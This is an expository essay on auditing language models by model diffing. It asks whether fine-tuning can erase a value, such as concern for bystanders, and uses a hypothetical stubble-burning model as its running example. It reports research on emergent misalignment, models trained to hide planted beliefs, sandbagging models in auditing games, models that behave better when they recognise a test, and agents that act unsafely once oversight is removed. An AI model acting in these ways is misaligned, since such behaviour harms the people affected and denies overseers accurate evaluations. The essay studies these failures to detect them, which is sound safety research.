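Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. The researchers' measure flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the original Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. In many of the cases it missed, the model may not have detected the harm.

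Models also differ in how well their moral judgement survives without refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, weakened refusal inside several open models and tested their moral judgement. In OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, but random changes of the same kind left it at about 0.75.

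A patching experiment suggests why. Reblitz-Richardson copied a growing number of moral directions between matched requests. In OLMo-3, increasing the number from one to 16 raised the effect on moral judgement from 5% to 66% of the full patch's effect, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%. In Llama, the two effects were similar, at 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 may therefore depend on a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama depends on much more of what the model represents about right and wrong. The OLMo-3 result comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for a related comparison of the two effects includes zero.

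The separation also appears in languages other than English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English and several Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.90. At every layer, that direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied a refusal.

### When the fact is gone by the time of the choice

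AI agents that operate phones and computers show a similar gap between recognising harm and avoiding it. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave phone-use agents 144 harmful tasks and separately asked them to judge whether the tasks were harmful. One model recognised 68.8% of them as harmful and flagged none of 144 harmless tasks. But the agents still carried out many tasks they could recognise as harmful.

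Such agents may fail to stop because they no longer have the relevant fact available and so can't give it any weight, rather than because they know about the harm and don't care. *SEAM* (2026) asked computer-use agents whether to stop just as they were about to confirm an action. They answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact that made the action harmful was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

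For the stubble model, the auditor should therefore check whether the bystander feature is active where the model forms its advice, as well as at the word "smoke". If the feature is active at "smoke" but not where the advice is formed, the model could pass every recognition test and still give advice that ignores the drivers.

### Connections that a dictionary doesn't show

Even a feature that is present at the right token may have lost its influence. Suppose a later component adds

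z(r · m)

to the score for warning the farmer. Here z is the strength of the bystander feature, r is its direction, and m is the direction to which the component responds. With z = 1, r = (0, 3, 0) and m = (0, 1, 0), last year's model adds 3 to the score. If fine-tuning changes only m, to (1, 0, 0), this year's model adds nothing.

A crosscoder that reads the layer before this component receives identical activations from both models. It correctly gives the bystander latent a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and a cosine of 1, because the feature hasn't changed. The lost concern was in the connection between the bystander feature and the choice. A crosscoder at a later layer might find that a feature for warning the farmer is missing, but it wouldn't show which earlier features used to activate it.

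To find a broken connection, researchers have to study circuits, which are sets of components and the information they pass to each other. This is difficult when a decision involves many components. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each of OLMo-3's attention heads (the separate units in its attention modules) contributed specifically to refusal. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs also supplied 38% of what the model wrote at the token where the decision occurs.

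An auditor who only needs to know whether the connection has weakened doesn't need to trace all of it. They can change the bystander feature by the same amount in both stubble models and compare how much the advice changes. If the advice changes far less in this year's model, the feature has less weight in that model, wherever the connection broke.

### Did emergent misalignment remove a concern?

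Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The evidence from inside the model mostly concerns features it already had before this training, even though its behavior looks like a loss of values.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They compared the copies with the original using a single SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's base model. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000 to find those that affected misalignment.

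The strongest latent represented what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other latents represented sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. The researchers suggest that the base model learns many such characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens the ones that make bad answers more likely. Directions found with the Delta-Crosscoder also control this kind of misalignment in open models.

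The search ranked latents by how much they rose, so it couldn't show which had fallen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents that had fallen most. The latent that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and seems to represent the usual helpful assistant. Adding it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned copy without making the answers incoherent. Most of the other top latents concerned advice or answering questions. None was mainly about ethics or harm to others, although some were associated with words such as "ethical" and "respectful".

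*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. The harmful training strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

These results are easier to explain if something outweighed the models' concern for others than if training deleted it. One direction related to practical advice would be unlikely to bring back a concern that was completely gone. But the misalignment score only counts answers that are malicious or promote illegal or unethical acts, so a polite assistant that never thinks about drivers could score zero. The restored models may therefore have become polite again without regaining every concern they had before.

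Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the alternative explanation that fine-tuning gradually removes what chat training added. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on secure or insecure code, with full fine-tuning or with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. All four versions of the chat model moved back towards the base model to a similar degree, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80. Only the version trained on insecure code with LoRA moved towards the misaligned persona. It gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same code.

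Weakening the average effect of chat training therefore didn't produce broad misalignment on its own. But an average over thousands of features would hardly change if training removed one narrow concern, so the experiment can't rule out that kind of loss.

Training may also have damaged something other than a single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether the model becomes worse at keeping different characters apart. It proposes repeating the harmful training while preserving how the model answers as each character. If the assistant still becomes harmful, a shift towards harmful characters would be enough to explain the change.

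### What the reversal suggests

Wang and colleagues also undid much of the misalignment with more training. After 35 steps on secure code, using roughly 120 to 140 examples, one copy's misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Health advice couldn't have taught the model much about secure code or most other subjects, so the good behavior had probably survived in some form.

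The recovery wasn't complete. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent stayed above its original level.

Quick reversals may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first it seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Some of what looked like returning values may have been a response to example length.

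Reversal can also hide the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested further training on helpful and harmless answers, along with two other remedies. The models could pass the standard tests but still become broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues from the earlier training. Since training can suppress bad tendencies without removing them, a concern for others could plausibly survive harmful training in the same way. GPT-4o's general avoidance of harm seems most likely to have survived like this. These experiments didn't measure whether a narrow concern, such as regard for bystanders, also survived.

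### What would link a feature to a concern

Four kinds of evidence would make it reasonable to treat a feature as part of a concern. The table applies them to the bystander feature in last year's stubble model.

| Evidence | What the auditor would see | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The feature activates where the concern applies | It is active for a fire beside a busy road and for a loose dog, but not for a fire beside a closed road | A detector for smoke or for a particular word |
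| Changing the feature changes choices | Weakening it makes the model less willing to recommend a costly delay | A fact that the model represents but ignores |
| The effect holds across situations | It also affects a work plan or a drone flight, whether or not anyone will check the answer | A habit tied to one kind of question |
| Restoring the feature in the target restores the behavior | This year's model again recommends a delay for the busy road, but not for the closed one | A difference unrelated to the lost behavior |

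Labels based on a feature's top examples are weak evidence of the first kind. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs involved manners, prudence, taste or evidence. The SAE latents that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. An auditor could avoid this mistake by describing the danger to drivers without using words such as "danger" or "harm".

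For the second kind of evidence, weakening a feature can be more informative than strengthening it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured 53 traits in two models and found that steering added little to traits the models already showed strongly, such as empathy. If last year's stubble model nearly always recommends waiting, strengthening its bystander feature can't raise that rate much, even if the feature causes the advice.

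Consistency across situations is a demanding test. *AURA-Eval* (2026) removed oversight from scenarios in which AI agents had acted safely, and 52% of those cases became unsafe. In one scenario about sharing a file, all eight models compared shared it once oversight was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named the risk in its reasoning, but the other seven stopped treating the file's contents as risky, which suggests they no longer recognized the risk.

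Restoring a behavior by adding a feature doesn't by itself show that the feature represents a value. Adding the assistant latent made misaligned models behave well, but that latent seems to represent a style of answering rather than a particular value. The stubble test therefore includes a case where the road is closed. A direction that makes the model more cautious about everything would bring back the delay whether the road is open or closed, while a direction for harm to bystanders should bring it back only when there are drivers.

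### Absences that do no harm

Some missing features don't matter. If the bystander feature has merged into a general feature for harm to people, nothing important is lost as long as the model still distinguishes bystanders from the farmer when the difference matters and gives both enough weight.

Liga and colleagues provide evidence that models can make several kinds of value judgement without separate machinery for each kind. The attention heads that mattered for moral judgements accounted for about the same share of the effect on judgements about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. When the researchers switched these heads off, the difference between the models' judgements of acceptable and unacceptable behavior on a separate ethics test shrank by 37–39%. Switching off ten random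 heads shrank it by only 1–3%.

The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, they favoured the human annotators' category 81–92% of the time. They also often gave more weight to harming others than to the same harm to oneself. So a model without a special circuit for harm to others may still treat such harm differently from other kinds. These were stable models, though, and the study didn't follow a feature as it merged into a broader one.

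Losing a duplicate could be harmless too, but it might leave less room for error. Suppose last year's model had two copies of the bystander feature, and this year's has one. Each copy adds 2 to the score for a warning, and both models warn when the total is at least 2, so this year's model still warns. But if the farmer mentions being in a hurry and this subtracts 1, last year's model has a total of 3 and still warns, while this year's has a total of 1 and doesn't. The auditor should test cases where another consideration lowers the score before calling the missing copy redundant.

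### Do values have a location?

Researchers have strong evidence that single trait directions can be useful for auditing models. Wang and colleagues found that the rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fine-tuning subjects they compared. The latent rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models failed any of the main tests. Vetter and colleagues steered single features to make aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and to bring misaligned ones back to nearly their normal rate of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful training, so an auditor could prepare a test in advance.

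Other results suggest that a value has no single location. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 refusal directions, and the kind of refusal the models usually gave depended on the direction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by stopping a fixed set of features from growing stronger during training, but the misalignment came back with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice and found that steering it away from the misaligned persona during training raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%.

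Both sets of results can be right, because an auditor can use a direction as a warning sign even if it doesn't contain the whole value. If the reading along last year's bystander direction fell sharply on questions about busy roads, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. But a normal reading wouldn't prove that the concern was intact. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on human-written answers produced a model that gave misaligned answers while the toxic persona latent stayed fairly inactive. Many of the misaligned answers were also incoherent, so Wang and colleagues think a different effect was responsible.

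Failure to find a direction is even weaker evidence of a missing value. Zeng and colleagues' usual method couldn't produce an "evil" direction for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples the method needed. They then took a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model and it worked in the original, so the original could evidently respond to it all along.

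## Can simpler comparisons detect the loss as well?

In the stubble case, the first sign of trouble was that this year's model stopped mentioning drivers in its answers. An auditor could notice this without a crosscoder by asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers. Other methods that need little compute compare the models' average activations or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on things that training added, so an auditor looking for a loss has to adapt them.

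### Comparing the answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic ways to compare two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

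The other method runs all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE to find latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This SAE never receives the activations of the two models being compared, so the results don't show how well a crosscoder would have done.

Kempf and colleagues wanted hypotheses that generalize to new prompts, are interesting, and are neither too specific nor too vague. For generalization, a judge model read answers to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which one answer shows the behavior more strongly, and accuracy is how often, in those cases, the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work had merged the two into a single score, roughly

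frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

That score is 0.1 both for a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model, and for one that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time. A lost concern for bystanders would probably produce the first kind of difference, so an auditor needs to see frequency and accuracy separately.

Three language models rated interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5. The table gives one gap that the paper points out for each measure.

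| Measure | Models compared | Language-model method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency | Gemma 2 9B and a fine-tuned copy | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness | Qwen2.5 7B and a fine-tuned copy | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Gemma 2 9B and a fine-tuned copy | 4.17 | 2.71 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the language-model method, an improved version of an earlier one, performs about as well as the SAE method on generalization and interestingness, and usually describes differences more abstractly. Three of these four gaps favoured the SAE method, but the two methods were closer elsewhere, and the SAE method's higher frequency on Gemma comes from a small set of hypotheses. The difference in abstraction was the most consistent. For example, when the newer Gemini began using more tables, the language-model method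 reported that it organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. An auditor would much rather read a description like "warns less about other people" than a list of words that became rarer.

The Qwen copy had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected that its advice was harmful. The language-model method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. The Gemma copy had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found this. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to trigger it. Even on those, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

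A missing warning is easier to notice when comparing two models' answers than when reading one alone, because the other answer includes the warning. But if only two of the 1,000 prompts involve danger to a bystander, two missing warnings are probably too few to form a group. The auditor can write prompts about fires and loose dogs, but would have to already suspect that concern for bystanders is missing. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI auditor that searches for differences and then checks them, which could help if its tests include danger to bystanders.

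Differences in answer length can also mislead the auditor. The Qwen copy's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. A model that writes a seventh as much will leave out many warnings, regardless of what it represents about other people. The auditor should therefore ask for answers of equal length before attributing missing warnings to a lost concern.

### Comparing next-token scores

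A model might become less likely to warn the farmer but still do so most of the time. Its logits, the next-token scores it converts into probabilities, could change even though its answers would hardly change.

Kempf and colleagues tried looking for the tokens where two versions of Gemini disagreed most, and found mainly formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. *Diff Mining* adds up small changes over many texts instead. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate, for each possible next token v after a text x,

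Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original.

With the suggested settings, the comparison covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, although the texts were unrelated to baking.

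Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which looks for the same kind of clue in average activations. They used versions of the baking model whose training data included up to twice as much unrelated text as baking text. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an AI auditor given those tokens described the training more accurately. However, the comparison covered only one family of small Qwen models and used a version of ADL that ADL's developers had found weaker than their main version.

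### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another tries to find it. One game used a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. Some teams failed to uncover them even after tens of hours of work.

On an open copy of that model, Diff Mining's top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language with its own planted belief) and "atomic". Kocher and colleagues count tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. However, they had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens, and a token like "math" could fit many things. An auditor without the list would get good leads, but would still have to work out which belief was behind each token.

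Another auditing game is closer to the problem of detecting what a model lacks. It used models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their ability on certain tasks, so they appear to lack an ability they still have. The auditors examined two such models and three harmless decoys, and classified only one of the five correctly. Kocher and colleagues cite this result as a sign that auditing is hard, but they didn't run Diff Mining on those models.

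### Turning Diff Mining around

Diff Mining counts only the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, so as published it would miss the stubble model's loss. Suppose both models are given the prompt "Before lighting the field, check for" and produce these invented scores.

| Next token | Last year's logit | This year's logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| drivers | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| livestock | 5 | 5 | 0 |
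| embers | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The published method would put "embers" on its list. If the auditor swaps the two models, "drivers" comes first.

Swapping the models may not be enough if the texts are random. A model trained only on baking documents can lower its error by favouring baking words everywhere, which is why "cake" rose in unrelated texts. When training weakens regard for bystanders as a side effect, lowering the score of "drivers" in a film review doesn't reduce error in the same way. The choice of text mattered even for planted beliefs. Multilingual text brought out a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought out one about writing probabilities as odds, so the stubble auditor should use text about fires and roads.

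The tokens that became more likely are also worth reading, because a model that loses a restraint can become more likely to produce the tokens it used to suppress. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training of their test models, pornographic words often became more likely. They suggest this may be partly because earlier training had suppressed those words and the web text undid that suppression.

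### Exaggerating the difference

An auditor can also use the logits to write text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples each token from

amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits).

A positive α exaggerates whatever training changed. Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked one unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 times. Setting α to 0.3 raised that rate to one in 30.

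In another experiment, OLMo 2 1B became less reliable at refusing a request to say something hurtful. It refused in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied about once in 100 afterwards. When only 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused every time in ordinary sampling, but the amplified version complied once in 25. So amplification can reveal that a refusal is weakening before this is visible in normal answers. The experiment tested only one fairly mild request, though, and Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behavior is.

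For the stubble models, a positive α would help if warnings had fallen from 80% of answers to 70%, because the amplified model might give hardly any. If warnings have already stopped, a positive α can't reduce them further, but the auditor could use a negative one. At α = −1 the formula gives last year's model, and at α = −2 it exaggerates what last year's model did more. The logit for "drivers" becomes 2 − 2 × (2 − 6) = 10, and the logit for "embers" becomes 5 − 2 × (5 − 4) = 3. Text that kept mentioning drivers would strongly hint at what had gone missing, even to an auditor who hadn't thought of them. Goodfire uses only positive values, so nobody knows how well this would work on a real loss.

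### Reading the average change in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced ADL, which needs access to the models' activations but no dictionary. ADL runs both models on 10,000 random texts, subtracts one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, and averages the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. To interpret an average difference, the researchers insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and see which token it outputs. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the average difference and read what the model writes.

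They gave these clues to an AI auditor and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to each pair of models, the auditor identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An auditor without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Kassem and colleagues report that the Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on models like these, without needing an agent to question them.

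But the success rate depends on how narrow the training was. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the auditor's average score was no higher than the score for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and a concern that fades during ordinary training would probably leave even less of one.

Rare features are a problem here too. Ten thousand texts of five tokens each contain only 50,000 tokens, so a bystander feature that fires once in a million tokens would probably never fire in the sample. The average difference would then not show its loss.

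More relevant text helps, but the auditor still gets only one vector for all the changes at each position. In the earlier example with three-entry activations, that vector would mix the lost bystander feature with the smoke feature, which only changed direction.

### Where a crosscoder helps

A crosscoder can separate those two changes, and it can also learn from text that doesn't call for a warning. A news story about smoke on a motorway may activate last year's bystander feature even though nobody is asking for advice. A crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens has far more chances to detect such a feature than an auditor who compares answers to 1,000 prompts.

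The crosscoder's other advantage comes after the auditor has found a difference. Suppose one version of this year's model lacks the bystander feature, a second suppresses it, and a third has re-encoded it and no longer mentions the danger. If all three warn the farmer in 2% of answers, an auditor comparing answers would form the same hypothesis about each. A latent from last year's model gives the auditor a direction to translate, steer with and look for elsewhere. The crosscoder alone can't tell the three versions apart either. An auditor who already suspects this concern is involved could also get a direction more easily from a few hundred labelled questions.

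A crosscoder may not be the best dictionary for finding a lost feature. Dumas and colleagues found many more chat-specific latents with an SAE trained on the chat model, or on the difference in activations between the chat and base models, than with a crosscoder. The equivalent for a lost feature would be an SAE trained on last year's model, because training on this year's model wouldn't reward an SAE for learning a feature that model no longer has.

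Simple methods sometimes detect a loss that a crosscoder misses. If fine-tuning broke the connection between the bystander feature and the advice, a crosscoder that reads an earlier layer would miss the break, but the models' answers would show that the warnings had stopped. Comparing weights might locate the break. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behavior by keeping only the strongest direction of the difference between two models' weight matrices. A lost connection would also change the weights, but it might not be the strongest change.

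It makes sense to compare answers and logits first, since both comparisons take little compute. A crosscoder is most worth training when those comparisons find nothing, or when the auditor doesn't know which concern to ask about.

### What developers report

Anthropic has used several of these methods on its own models before release. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers trained one SAE on a snapshot from late in training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then measured which latents changed most between an early snapshot and the final model.

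On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or suspicious content were among those that rose most. When the researchers steered against directions related to recognizing a test, the model's misbehavior rate on 100 scenarios rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, while steering with random latents had no such effect. When they amplified the logit differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model became blunter and said more often that it was being tested.

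The researchers also looked at the latents that fell. Two of them represented mystical, often harmful AI characters and attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. On questions about the model's opinions, the latent that fell most represented an AI reflecting on itself, and Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to do this. The steering tests didn't include any of these latents, so their effect on the model's behavior is less certain.

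The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 comes closer to a search for concerns the model lost. It includes a table of latents that became less active during training. On a blackmail test, a latent for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions had the fifth-largest drop. On a test of flattery, a latent for showing users appreciation and empathy had the eighth-largest. Anthropic says the significance of the changes on the misbehavior tests is unclear, and suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories or role-play.

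A fall in a feature's average activation could mean that the feature is disappearing, that the model uses it less often, or that the model represents it in a direction the SAE captures poorly. Even a latent whose average activation is unchanged may no longer have the same effect. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists among its limitations that a feature's effects can change during training and that the SAEs may be too small to capture every relevant feature.

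The comparison also depends on the text used. On some of the Sonnet 4.5 tests, the averages covered the model's own answers as well as the prompts. If this year's stubble model stopped writing about drivers, the average activation of a latent that fires on the word "drivers" would fall for that reason alone. Running both models on last year's answers would remove this effect. If the bystander latent's average still fell sharply on those answers, the auditor would have a reason to begin the slower tests for suppression and re-encoding.
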